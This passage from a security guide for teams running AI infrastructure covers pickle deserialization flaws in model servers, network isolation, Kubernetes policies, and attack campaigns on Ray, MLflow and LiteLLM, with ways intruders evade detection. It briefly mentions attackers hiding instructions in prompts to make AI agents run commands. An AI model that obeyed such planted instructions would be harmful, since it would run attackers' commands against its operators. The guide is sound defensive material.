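| Repair | What it prevents | Cost | Mistake that undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only format, such as JSON or plain msgpack | Messages that run code when a program reads them | Developers must define each message; JSON is bulky for tensors | Sending some of the data to pickle anyway |
| Signed messages | Messages from anyone without the key | Distributing a key; a calculation for every message | Unpickling before checking the signature, or leaking the key |
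| CURVE, ZeroMQ's built-in encryption | Eavesdropping, and strangers' messages if the server checks clients' keys | Managing keys; processor time | Accepting every client's key |
| Local sockets | Connections from other machines | All the processes must be on one machine | File permissions that let every user connect |
| Private interface | Connections from outside the private network | A separate network or strict firewall rules | Software that ignores the setting, or an intruder already on the network |

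Replacing pickle with a data-only format is the best fix because it removes the step that can run code from a message, whoever sent it. The other four measures control who can send or read messages but leave pickle in place, so an intruder who takes over one trusted process can still use pickle to take over others.

Developers have undermined data-only formats in several ways. While coordinating the SGLang reports, CERT/CC proposed a patch that tried to read each message as msgpack and fell back to pickle if that failed. An attacker could send a pickle, which would fail to parse as msgpack and then be loaded as a pickle. The patch also limited the broker to 127.0.0.1 by default, which Orca concluded would have stopped remote attacks.

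LMDeploy checked the type of each object only after unpickling it, when any code in the message had already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists versions from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0 as affected. The fix replaces pickle with JSON and checks each message's fields before using it.

SGLang also tried to filter pickle data by blocking a list of dangerous functions, but CERT/CC reported in July 2026 that the list was incomplete and attackers could bypass it. A list of permitted types, like the one LMCache now uses, is safer because it rejects anything the developers didn't anticipate.

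TensorRT-LLM signs messages with HMAC, in which the sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Jupyter protects messages to its kernels in a similar way. Signing suits an existing program because the messages can stay the same. But unless the signed messages include a counter or timestamp, an attacker could record a valid one and send it again.

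ZeroMQ's CURVE encrypts the connection and can also identify both sides. A client needs the server's public key, but the server accepts any client that has it unless the operator gives the server a list of permitted clients. Encrypting ZeroMQ doesn't protect KV cache that travels by RDMA. It also wouldn't have fixed the LMDeploy vulnerability because, as HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains, LMDeploy would have authenticated to whichever machine the attacker's web request named.

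None of the message formats protects against memory errors. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, has an optional server that splits a model's work across several machines. This server skipped a size check in one unusual case, so a caller without credentials could write to memory outside the intended area. The flaw, CVE-2026-137567, affects builds b11450 to b12657. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that build b12658 fixes it.

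Operators usually can't change a server's message format, but they can install the version that removed pickle. They can also use local sockets if everything runs on one machine, or keep the channel on a private network if it doesn't. Signing or CURVE is worth adding if the software supports it, especially when other teams' machines share that network.

### Why a score of 9.8 may not apply

A CVSS base score is calculated on the assumption that the vulnerable feature is on and the attacker has a specified kind of access. LMCache's CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8 is for a server that other machines can reach. If the server listens only on 127.0.0.1, an attacker first needs to run something on that machine. Rescoring for an attacker with local access and an ordinary user account gives 7.8.

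The Mooncake scores also depend on such assumptions. The first flaw scored 9.0, partly on the assumption that the attacker is on the same local network. OSV's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) gives the second flaw 9.8, while OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) gives it 10.0 on the assumption that the damage can spread beyond vLLM. These scores are relevant only to teams that use Mooncake.

The team of four runs a recent vLLM on one machine, without Mooncake or LMCache, so none of the vLLM and LMCache pickle flaws in this section affects them. Using a single machine wouldn't have been enough on its own, because SGLang's broker listened on every interface even when all its processes were on the same computer. A flaw with a score of 7.8 still justifies updating, especially on a shared GPU server.

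### Checking a server that spans several machines

If the team later splits a larger model across two machines, they should check the internal channels before giving anyone access:

1. Turn off features they don't need. Update vLLM and add-ons such as LMCache and Mooncake separately.
2. On each machine, set VLLM_HOST_IP to that machine's address on the private network. The "--host" option controls only the web interface.
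3. Start the server with all the features it will use, send it a few prompts, and list the listening ports on both machines. Some ports open only when a feature starts.
4. From a computer outside the cluster, try each port with `nc -vz ADDRESS PORT`. An error in a web browser doesn't show that a ZeroMQ port is closed, because ZeroMQ doesn't use the web's protocol.
5. Allow only the two machines to connect to the internal ports, and limit which machines they can connect to themselves.

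The third step matters even if the address setting is correct, because PyTorch may not use that address. In SGLang, PyTorch's coordination service uses port 29600 by default. llama.cpp's work-sharing server uses port 50052.

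## Separating networks and limiting what running code can reach

Notebooks and task runners have to run code, so they need containment, which limits what running code can reach, as well as access control over who can run it. Containment is useful even when authentication works, because a colleague can install a malicious package or lose a laptop with a valid token on it.

### Building the boundary

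The following order closes the widest openings first, and each step helps even if the team never gets to the next.

1. Give the notebook, Ray and model servers private addresses only. Nobody can connect to a private address directly from the internet. The machines can still download packages through a NAT gateway, which lets outgoing connections and their replies through.
2. Deny incoming traffic by default. Start with no rules, then add one for each connection somebody needs, naming its source and port.
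3. Put one gateway in front of the services. It checks each person's login and forwards only permitted requests, and no other machine accepts connections from the office or the internet.
4. Turn on TLS between users and the gateway. If other teams share the internal network, encrypt the connections behind the gateway too.
5. Write rules for traffic between the internal services, so that the notebook server, for example, can reach Ray's job port but not vLLM's internal ports.

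Step 5 is easy to skip because everything works without it, but its rules also help when a flaw has no patch yet. For example, when The Hacker News reported an unpatched flaw in LMCache, a team that needed to run LMCache on several machines could have allowed connections only from its own vLLM servers.

The gateway can be an ordinary reverse proxy, which OpenVINO's developers recommend for encrypting traffic and authorizing users of their model server. The gateway is also a valuable target because it can reach all the services and may hold their credentials. The LiteLLM gateway, for example, forwards prompts to many companies' models and stores the keys for them. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that Wiz found 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways still accepting the example administrator key. In Wiz's tests, using that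 key exposed the stored keys and led to access to cloud accounts.

Bifrost, another AI gateway, had a flaw that let attackers run commands on it without credentials when authentication for its management functions was off. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) gives "transports/v2.1.0" as the fixed version. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems that included exploiting the LiteLLM gateway, collecting credentials and mining cryptocurrency. A gateway therefore needs a new administrator key, a management interface that only administrators can reach, and prompt updates. The rules in step 5 also limit what an intruder can reach from the gateway.

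Ray can use mutual TLS between its own processes, but leaves it off by default. According to Ray's configuration guide, TLS slows small workloads considerably and large ones relatively less. The certificate must list every name that other machines use for the head node, or connections fail. The guide's manual set-up for Kubernetes stores the private key that signs the certificates in a Secret, so anyone who can read that Secret could issue themselves a valid certificate.

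### Kubernetes network policies

Kubernetes runs containers in groups of one or more called pods, each with its own network address. By default, any pod can connect to any other. A NetworkPolicy restricts certain pods by listing the connections they may make or accept.

According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, once any policy covers a pod's incoming traffic, the pod accepts only connections that some policy allows. Outgoing traffic works the same way but needs its own rules. A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends, while replies pass automatically.

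Kubernetes network policies can only add permissions, so a strict policy can't override one that allows everything. To deny traffic by default, an administrator creates a policy that covers every pod in a namespace (a named section of the cluster) and allows nothing. Other policies then permit the connections people need.

Small mistakes in a policy file can matter a lot. The following rule lets notebook pods in the research team's namespaces reach Ray's job port:

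```yaml
ingress:
- from:
  - namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        team: research
    podSelector:
      matchLabels:
        app: notebook
  ports:
  - protocol: TCP
    port: 8265
```

A dash in front of `podSelector` would make the rule admit every pod in the research team's namespaces, plus any notebook pod in the policy's own namespace. The command `kubectl describe networkpolicy` shows how Kubernetes parsed the rule.

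A correct policy can also have less effect than it appears to, or none:

| Situation | What happens | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster's network plugin doesn't enforce policies | Kubernetes accepts the policy, but all traffic still passes | Install a plugin that enforces them |
| A pod uses the host's network | Most plugins treat its traffic as the machine's own and ignore policies for the pod | Avoid host networking |
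| A connection comes from the machine the pod runs on | Kubernetes always allows it | Limit who can log in to that machine |
| A pod starts before the plugin has processed a new policy | The pod may run unprotected for a short time | Deny traffic in the namespace before creating pods |
| Someone creates a new namespace | It has no policies, so all traffic passes | Add a default-deny policy at the same time |

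Network policies work only if the cluster's network plugin supports them, so the plugin is the first thing to check. SCS's *KaaS Networking Standard* lists Flannel as a plugin that doesn't support them by itself, although administrators can combine it with Calico, which does. In the Jupyter forum thread *Disable internet access for users on JupyterHub*, a reply warns that JupyterHub's installer will create its policies even on a cluster that ignores them. The administrator would then see the right policies in place, but they would have no effect.

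Kubernetes can't log the connections that a network policy blocks, so the best way to test a policy is to try to connect to the protected port from a temporary pod that should not have access. The connection should succeed before the policy exists and fail afterwards. Users allowed to run `kubectl port-forward` can still reach the port, because their traffic emerges inside the pod.

Needing a policy in every namespace is a nuisance when several teams share a cluster. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview* that Google's Kubernetes service now offers a policy for the whole cluster, though only as a preview.

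### Red Hat's controlled network for Ray

Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a commercial platform built on Kubernetes, applies three protections to every Ray cluster that users create on it. Red Hat calls the design a "controlled network environment":

- Network policies confine traffic to the Ray cluster and block other pods.
- Mutual TLS protects communication within the cluster, and the platform issues the certificates automatically.
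- People open the Ray dashboard through the platform's own login.

This is a good example to follow because a data scientist gets all three without doing anything. It provides much of the isolated network that Ray's developers expect a platform provider to build.

The main weakness is that people need to submit jobs from notebooks. A 2024 Red Hat design task limited access to the head node's web interface to KubeRay's controller and pods in the cluster's own namespace, but it also required that data scientists be able to connect from a notebook and submit jobs. An intruder in a notebook could try to do the same. The description of version 3.0 sounds stricter, but it also includes a promise that existing workflows will continue, so administrators should test which pods can still connect.

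KubeRay 1.7, released in August 2026, offers similar protections outside Red Hat's platform. Anyscale's *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026) labels both the network policies and the automatic certificates as alpha features, and an administrator has to turn them on. The policies can deny incoming traffic, outgoing traffic or both, but every mode allows traffic on all ports between pods of the same Ray cluster.

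Ray's guide to network policies describes several problems to expect:

- Pods can start before KubeRay has created their policies. A default-deny policy for the namespace closes this gap, but it should cover only the directions that the chosen mode controls.
- Blocking outgoing traffic also blocks DNS. The workers then can't find the head node, and the cluster doesn't start until someone adds a rule for DNS.
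- The autoscaler needs access to the Kubernetes API. The right rule depends on the network plugin, and one that works with Amazon's plugin fails with Calico.

One of the guide's examples also calls the setting `networkIsolation`, while the others call it `networkPolicy`. Kubernetes can drop a field it doesn't recognize, so using the wrong name could leave the cluster with no network policy. Once the configuration is applied, `kubectl get networkpolicy` should list one policy for the head and at least one for the workers.

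### Limiting what the code can touch

The boundary still admits colleagues, and anyone who has stolen a colleague's access. The following steps limit the damage their code can do:

1. Run each service as an ordinary user. In Kubernetes, "runAsNonRoot: true" prevents a container from starting as root, and "allowPrivilegeEscalation: false" prevents its programs from gaining extra rights.
2. Refuse privileged containers and host mounts. A privileged container has nearly the same power over the machine as root, and using a GPU doesn't require one. Mounting Docker's control socket is just as dangerous, because code in the container can then start another container with any access it likes.
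3. Give each service its own cloud credentials, with few permissions and a short life.
4. Block the cloud metadata address.
5. Limit outgoing connections to the destinations that the work requires.
6. Run separate clusters for groups that don't trust each other.

A training job may need to read one dataset and write to one results folder. It rarely needs to list every storage bucket or read stored passwords. That last kind of permission gave intruders an SSH key in the Marimo incident. Credentials that expire after an hour are harder to misuse elsewhere, but an intruder who is still in the notebook can usually request new ones, so expiry mainly helps after someone has removed the intruder.

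The setup in JupyterHub's Kubernetes guide withholds Kubernetes credentials from notebooks by default, because users could use them to gain more privileges or read other people's files. Administrators can do the same for other pods by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. A Ray head node with autoscaling needs Kubernetes credentials, so its account should have permission to manage only its own Ray cluster.

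On most clouds, a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 provides a machine with information about itself. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* says that every AWS virtual machine can reach the service by default and get credentials for the machine's role from it. Pods can normally reach it too, according to Rancher's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices*, so code in a notebook may get the machine's permissions. JupyterHub's guide says its installer has blocked notebooks from reaching the address since version 0.6.

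Elsewhere, the administrator has to block the metadata address. VMware gives a sample policy that allows outgoing traffic to every IPv4 address except this one. Since policies only add permissions, a second policy that allows all outgoing traffic would make the address reachable again. AWS's newer version of the service, IMDSv2, requires callers to obtain a session token first. That blocks many forged requests, but code running on the machine can request a token too.

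Stricter outbound rules can improve safety but make notebooks less convenient to use. In another forum thread, *Restrict singleuser pods from accessing each other (network policy configuration)*, an administrator wanted to stop notebooks from connecting to one another. Blocking all outgoing traffic except DNS, SSH and web connections worked, but it also cut users off from other systems they needed. An incoming rule that allows only the hub and its proxy to reach port 8888 on the notebook servers would fit the problem better.

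Allowing all web traffic also makes it easy for an intruder to send out stolen data. The Qubitstrike intruder sent credentials through Telegram, which a rule for web traffic would have permitted. Kubernetes policies identify outside destinations by IP address, not domain name, so a team that wants to allow only its package index and storage needs a proxy with a list of permitted sites.

Ray's namespaces are no substitute for separate clusters. Ray's configuration guide says that jobs in different namespaces "can't access each other", but Ray's security guide, which is the one to rely on, contradicts this. Each cluster also needs its own credentials, or a job in one could read another's data from storage.

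### When a container isn't enough

Containers on the same machine share the host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel or in the GPU driver can let code escape its container. A virtual machine provides stronger isolation because it has its own kernel. So does a sandbox such as gVisor, which handles most of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. Both take more work to set up, particularly with GPUs, and can slow programs down.

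The team of four can reasonably use ordinary containers for its own training code. A stronger sandbox is worthwhile when strangers submit code, users on the same machine don't trust each other, or a language model writes the code. Someone may be able to influence the model's code by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

vLLM's demonstration Python tool is an example, because its container may let the model's code reach the metadata address and PyTorch's unprotected internal ports. vLLM's developers suggest that production services use their own sandbox with stricter isolation. A virtual machine alone wouldn't solve this problem, because it can reach the same addresses unless a network rule stops it.

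### Leaking one user's data to another inside vLLM

Sandboxes and network rules don't separate users whose requests share one process. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed what an intruder inside a model server could do to these users.

vLLM stores each request's KV cache in blocks of GPU memory and keeps a record of which blocks belong to which request. The researchers used a known remote code execution flaw, CVE-2025-24357, to run their own code in a version of vLLM older than 0.8.0. The code changed the lookup so that every request used the first request's blocks. They then sent two prompts at the same time, one introducing the user as Alice and the other as Bob. Both users received a reply that greeted Alice.

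The GPU ran only its normal programs during the attack, so a check for unfamiliar GPU code would have found nothing. Outbound network rules wouldn't have helped either, because the server sent Alice's name to Bob in an ordinary answer.

The test leaked one name between two simulated users, and it required code execution first. An intruder with that access has simpler options, such as reading prompts from the server's main memory. The result matters most for systems that encrypt prompts in main memory and assume this is enough.

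In a defense called GIFT, vLLM handles only encrypted data. A separate virtual machine, the monitor, holds each user's key and has sole control of the GPUs. It tracks which user owns each region of GPU memory and stops vLLM from mixing different users' regions. The monitor has about 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 in vLLM, so there is much less code to check for mistakes.

In the researchers' tests, GIFT reduced the number of requests a busy server could handle by at most 5%, and a version that also protects data from the cloud provider reduced it by up to 10.7%. GIFT does not cover timing leaks or wrong answers. The researchers assume users will notice badly wrong answers, but users may miss one that comes with fluent reasoning, as GRIEF's corrupted arithmetic answer did.

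GIFT also requires users' devices to encrypt their prompts, so an operator can't enable it alone. Separate model servers are the practical choice for now.

### Going after cloud credentials through MLflow

In August 2026, attackers tried to steal cloud credentials from MLflow servers without running any code on them. MLflow can use a webhook to notify another web address when something happens to a model. Its webhook test function sends a request and shows the caller the reply.

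MLflow checked the address that the caller supplied, but according to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), it then followed redirects without checking their destinations. It also looked up the host name again before connecting, so an attacker could change the address after the check, much as in DNS rebinding. Either flaw could cause the server to contact the cloud metadata service and pass the reply to the attacker.

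The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, has a CVSS score of 9.3. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the default server offered this function without authentication. The security company watchTowr said attacks began within hours of the CVE's assignment. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on August 19.

SecurityWeek quotes watchTowr as saying that the flaw affects all MLflow versions before 3.15.0, but Rapid7 (2026) gives a narrower range, from 3.3.0 up to the fix in 3.15.0. Rapid7 adds that the flaw doesn't bypass MLflow's built-in login, so only people with valid credentials could exploit it on a server with the login turned on.

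There is strong public evidence of attempted thefts, but weaker evidence of successful ones. In Cyber Daily, a watchTowr researcher says the company's honeypots recorded attackers trying to extract credentials from cloud-hosted servers. Neither article names a victim.

Blocking the metadata address would have prevented this attack, and IMDSv2 probably would have too, because the attacker would have needed to control more of the request than its destination. On a server with neither protection, the damage depended on the permissions of the machine's role. Running MLflow as an ordinary user in a strong sandbox wouldn't have prevented the attack, because MLflow itself sent the request.

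### A worked example

Suppose the team of four moves its services to six machines in a cloud network: a notebook server, a Ray head node with three workers, and a vLLM server. At first, each service listens on all interfaces. Anyone on the internet can reach the notebook and vLLM servers, and every machine in the office or the cloud network can reach every port.

Besides the Ray ports already described, every Ray node uses the range 10002 to 19999 for worker processes and several ports that Ray picks at random. vLLM opens internal ports as well as 8000. A reply in the forum thread *Vllm sockets usecase (criu, k8s, checkpointing)* says that vLLM doesn't expose these to outsiders, but vLLM's security guide warns that PyTorch may open one on all interfaces even when vLLM runs on a single machine.

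The team follows the boundary steps and adds a gateway:

| Connection from | Can reach before | Can reach after |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Notebook 8888; vLLM 8000 | Gateway 443 |
| An office laptop | Every open port on all six machines | Gateway 443 |
| The gateway | Not yet installed | Notebook 8888; Ray head 8265; vLLM 8000 |
| The notebook server | Every open port on the other five machines | Ray head 8265; gateway 443 |
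| A Ray node | Every open port on the other five machines | Every port on the other three Ray nodes |
| The vLLM server | Every open port on the other five machines | None of the other five |

The table leaves out administrators' SSH access and the machines' connections to cloud storage. The notebook sends its prompts through the gateway because a direct connection to port 8000 would also let it reach the paths that vLLM's API key doesn't protect.

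Each of the original six machines could open a connection to the other five, which made 30 possible connections. There are now 13, and 12 of those are between Ray nodes. Ray needs these 12 and uses some random ports, so the simplest rule is to allow all traffic between its nodes. On AWS, the team can do this with a security group that has itself as an allowed source.

Now suppose someone steals the notebook's Jupyter token. From the internet, the token no longer works by itself, because the gateway asks for a login first. If the thief has a colleague's gateway login as well, they can still do a good deal:

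| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on the notebook server and read its files | Yes | Yes |
| Run code on all four Ray nodes | Yes | Yes, if Ray's token is on the notebook server |
| Send prompts to vLLM | Yes | Yes, if an API key is on the notebook server |
| Pause vLLM or change its weights | Yes | No |
| Use the notebook machine's cloud role | Read and change all the team's storage | Read one storage bucket |
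| Send files to any website | Yes | Only to permitted sites |

The list of permitted sites should name the team's own storage bucket, as with TorchServe's "allowed_urls". Otherwise, an attacker can upload stolen files to another bucket.

The largest remaining risk is the connection from the notebook to Ray. An attacker who can submit jobs also gets the Ray nodes' files and cloud permissions, so limiting the notebook's role achieves little if the Ray nodes can read everything. The team could keep Ray's token off the notebook server and submit jobs from their laptops through the gateway. If that is too inconvenient, they should give the Ray nodes only the access they would be willing to give anyone who gets into the notebook.

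## Patching in time, noticing an intrusion and recovering

Attackers often start using a newly published flaw within a day, which is faster than most teams install updates. Some intrusions, including both large campaigns against open Ray clusters, can't be prevented by installing an update because none exists. A team must therefore be able to block attacks on a flaw before patching it, and to recognize and remove an intruder who gets in anyway.

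### How fast an advisory becomes an attack

LMDeploy, the model server with the pickle flaw described earlier, had a different flaw in April 2026. As with vLLM, a user could make the server fetch an internal address by putting it in an image prompt. This is server-side request forgery, not code execution. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the timeline, in UTC:

| When | Event | Time left before the first recorded attack |
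|---|---|---|
| April 18, 15:09 | An advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository | 3 days, 12 hours and 26 minutes |
| April 20, 21:16 | NVD creates the CVE entry | 30 hours and 19 minutes |
| April 21, 15:04 | The advisory appears on GitHub's main list | 12 hours and 31 minutes |
| April 22, 03:35 | Someone attacks Sysdig's honeypot | None |

The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to get cloud credentials from the metadata service, looked for databases on the same machine, and called a function that can disconnect parts of an LMDeploy cluster.

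Sysdig counts from the third row because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search. That starting point is fair for a team that relies on GitHub's main list, but a team subscribed to LMDeploy's repository would have had three and a half days. Sysdig also set up its honeypot only after the main listing appeared, so it couldn't have recorded an earlier attack.

Someone who read new advisories every morning at 9:00 UTC would have learned of the flaw more than five hours after this attack. Defenders had even less time to respond to the Marimo flaw. Sysdig suspects that AI helped the attackers in both cases, but both advisories had enough detail for a person to write the attack by hand.

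### Closing a new flaw

1. Keep a list of every package and add-on with its version, and subscribe to security alerts from each project's repository. CVE alerts and the KEV catalog are only backups. LMDeploy's flaw wasn't in the catalog when Sysdig published its findings.
2. Work out who can reach the flaw. Check that the installed version has it and that the affected feature is on, then use the earlier port tests to see who can connect.
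3. Block it on the network. Close the port, make the gateway refuse the path, or turn the feature off. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggests a reverse proxy that removes image addresses from requests.
4. Upgrade and restart. A running server keeps the old code in memory until it restarts, and a container image keeps the old version until someone rebuilds it. Afterwards, ask the running service for its version and repeat the requests without a credential, because an upgrade can change a default.
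5. Search the logs for earlier use of the flaw, starting before the advisory's date. Sysdig recommends replacing the cloud credentials of every LMDeploy server at version 0.12.2 or earlier that the public could reach.

Blocking comes before upgrading because it usually takes minutes and is easy to undo, while an upgrade may break a model that people depend on. The block shouldn't replace the upgrade, since an intruder inside the network may get past it. LMDeploy 0.12.3 fixes this flaw, but a server needs 0.16.0 to be safe from the pickle flaw too.

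The table gives reasonable targets for a small team dealing with a flaw that exposes credentials or runs code:

| Who can reach it | Block | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet, without a credential | Within an hour or two, or shut the service down | The same day |
| Anyone on the office or cloud network | The same day | Within a few days |
| Only people who have logged in | If the upgrade has to wait | Within a week |
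| Nobody, because the feature is off | Make sure it stays off | With the next routine update |

A team of four has nobody on duty at 3:35 a.m., so it can't reliably meet the first row's targets. Its best protection is to keep its services out of that row. If LMDeploy had been behind the gateway described earlier, an attacker would have needed a colleague's login to send it a prompt, and the team could have dealt with the flaw the next day.

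### The first ShadowRay campaign

Patching couldn't have protected open Ray clusters, because the attackers used the disputed Jobs API, which had no patch. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported the first campaign, which it named ShadowRay, after finding hundreds of compromised clusters. Most of those it examined were already running cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells, which are connections that a victim's machine opens to an attacker, who can then run commands on it.

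Oligo says the attacks had gone on for at least seven months, but the earliest miner it found dates from February 21, 2024. Oligo counts from September 5, 2023, when an address linked to that miner began accepting connections on the relevant port, according to public scan data. The attackers could have used that address for something else until February, so the attacks may have started later than Oligo says.

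On the clusters, Oligo found passwords for production databases, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It also found Hugging Face tokens that would have let an intruder replace a company's published models. Job histories show that attackers read the file of password hashes on some machines. Oligo shows only that an intruder could have taken most of the other credentials, but their owners still had to treat them as stolen, because a job can read a file without leaving a trace.

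Oligo also used the rental prices of similar machines to estimate that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost $1 billion. That figure doesn't measure what the attackers earned or the victims lost.

### The wave of November 2025

A different group was behind the campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz reported in November 2025. It worked roughly like this:

1. A small test job made the cluster contact a domain the attackers were watching. Any cluster that did so had run their code.
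2. Further jobs downloaded scripts from GitLab. When a script failed, the error appeared in Ray's job log, where the attackers could read it and adjust the next attempt.
3. One script asked Ray for a list of working nodes and sent a task to each. Ray's own scheduler then spread the malware, with no need to break into the other machines.
4. The scripts installed miners under harmless names such as "dns-filter". The miners sent encrypted traffic through port 443, so it resembled ordinary web browsing.
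5. To survive a restart, the attackers added system services, lines in .bashrc and a scheduled task that downloaded their latest script every 15 minutes. They also added their own SSH key to the root account.

The attackers used some clusters to look for other open clusters and to attack websites. On the compromised machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz found the root password for a production database and, in one case, a shared drive with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets.

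GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, after Oligo reported them. They returned with a GitHub repository on November 10. GitHub blocked their account there on November 17, and they opened another within two hours. Few AI teams could block GitHub at their own firewall, because they download code from it too. Removing an attacker's account also leaves the miners and SSH keys on machines the attacker has already infected.

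### What Oligo saw and what it inferred

The job histories and scripts are good evidence of how the attackers got in and spread. Some of the other claims rest on less.

One script reserved 60% of a cluster's processors. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe this as a limit that kept the miners from being noticed, but they also report compromised clusters running at 99% or 100%. This may be partly because a reservation in Ray only affects scheduling, so a task that reserves two processors can use more unless something else stops it. Rival groups were also mining on the same clusters. An alarm set at 90% could miss a miner that stays within a 60% limit, so it is better to look for heavy use when none of the team's jobs are running.

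The evidence for hidden GPU mining is similarly mixed. Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use on a machine with 23.9 GB of GPU memory occupied, which Lumelsky and Elbaz take as the sign of a miner. A loaded but idle model would give the same readings. However, the attackers downloaded a GPU miner in the second phase, which makes mining more plausible.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also infer that AI wrote some of the scripts, from their comments, structure and unnecessary messages. They may be right, but a defender would find the same jobs in the history either way. They say the operation "could have been active since September 2024", which is more tentative than the dates of the repositories. Oligo's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its broader claims about the campaign, but it doesn't undermine the captured scripts.

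### What honeypots add

Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a honeypot that imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM, Jupyter and the LiteLLM gateway. It has no model behind it and replies with prewritten answers, varying a few details. InferD never runs what a visitor sends, and a firewall rule blocks new outgoing connections, so attackers can't use it to reach anyone else.

Over eight weeks from May to July 2026, one InferD server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. Three addresses sent 601 requests containing a credential-stealing program to the server's imitation of LiteLLM, through a function that tests connections to MCP tools. On a real server, that function can start any program the request names.

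The researchers examined the program without running it. It was designed to search the settings of every running process for about 80 named secrets, then read configuration files and mounted passwords. It would then request credentials from the cloud metadata service and use them to open the victim's password stores. A second version, which appeared three days later, could also search Kubernetes. Requests from all three addresses carried the same unusual User-Agent, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily a single attacker.

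The program would have returned the stolen data in the reply to the original request. A monitor for unusual outgoing connections would miss this transfer, although it might detect the earlier contact with the metadata service.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes the same method of returning output on the company's LiteLLM honeypots. One attacker there installed a miner and deleted its files while it was still running, which left little evidence on the disk. On a honeypot for the agent-building tool Langflow, another attacker put a miner in a folder called ".claude", which an administrator could easily mistake for a coding assistant's settings.

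The attackers Wiz observed also tried to make AI agents run commands by hiding instructions in prompts. Wiz saw the resulting commands but not the prompts, so the example prompt it published is a reconstruction. Its study shows which methods attackers use but gives no totals, so we can't tell from it how common each method is.

Attack totals can also be misleading. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions against its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days, mostly with simple queries to find out which models would respond. GreyNoise thinks that a professional attacker was behind these sessions, but that security researchers probably ran a separate campaign in the same data.

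None of these honeypots can show how many real companies attackers got into or what they took. Skilled attackers may also recognize a decoy and leave. InferD, for example, answers in milliseconds, while a real model may need seconds. Nobody used its planted credentials during the eight weeks, but this doesn't mean planted credentials are useless, because Hammouchi and Lenzini hadn't put them anywhere attackers collect stolen keys, and the stealing program never ran.

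Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, describes malware called PoeLLM that mostly infected servers running AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Together with Oligo's clusters, these infections show that attackers compromise real systems as well as probing decoys, though a count of infected servers doesn't measure how much data the victims lost.

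### Signs of an intruder

The behavior of these attackers suggests where to look, but a careful intruder could avoid almost every sign:

| Sign | Where to look | How a careful intruder avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| A job that nobody on the team submitted | Ray's job history, copied regularly to another machine | Deletes the job, or gives it the name of a real script |
| Heavy GPU use that the dashboard doesn't show | Power meters, or the time a standard job takes | Mines only when no one is working, or only steals data |
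| New scheduled tasks, services, SSH keys or lines in .bashrc | A comparison with a clean machine | Stays in memory and accepts losing access at a restart |
| Traffic to unfamiliar destinations | Firewall and DNS logs kept outside the machine | Sends data back in a normal reply, or through GitHub |
| A model server or gateway that starts a shell | Software that records which program started which | Runs code inside the existing process |
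| Someone using a planted fake cloud key | An alert from the service that issued the key | Tests keys elsewhere first, or ignores them |

The fifth sign works much better for vLLM or LiteLLM than for Jupyter and Ray, where people start programs all day. For Jupyter and Ray, the job history and the planted fake key are more useful. A fake key costs almost nothing, and no colleague has a reason to use it, so an alert deserves immediate attention. The team of four could put one on the notebook server and another on each Ray node.

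A compromised machine can also report false readings. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes an intrusion that Elastic Security Labs observed in late October 2026. The attacker got in through an exposed Ray job agent, which listens on port 52365, and later gained root access. They installed a rootkit to hide their programs and altered the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools use to read GPU activity.

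The tools then reported 0% GPU use while the miner ran. The altered library also returned random temperatures of 36 to 46°C and random power readings of 100 to 200 watts. Comparing Ray's dashboard with NVIDIA's command-line tool might not have exposed the miner, because both could have been reading the same false figures.

A measurement taken outside the machine is harder to fake. On hardware it owns, a team can read the power draw from the power supply or a meter in the rack. Outside measurements are harder to get for rented machines. Some cloud dashboards get their GPU figures from a program on the machine itself, so the altered library could falsify those figures too. The bill may not reveal the intrusion either, since a rented GPU usually costs the same whether it is busy or idle. The bill rises only if the intruder starts more machines, for example through Ray's autoscaler.

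The team could instead time the same short training job each day. A miner competing for the GPU would usually slow the job down, unless the miner stops when other work begins. The cloud provider's network logs are another outside record, because an intruder on the machine can't edit them without the necessary cloud permissions.

A team can do all of this without full-time security staff. Once a week, someone can compare Ray's job list with what colleagues remember running, review the destinations of outgoing connections, and check for new SSH keys and scheduled tasks. Alerts for the fake keys should go to someone's phone at any hour.

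### Recovering after an intrusion

Suppose the fake key on one of the team's Ray nodes sets off an alert. Stopping only the miner would leave the SSH key and scheduled task in place, and the intruder would still have every password they had copied. A safer recovery has five steps.

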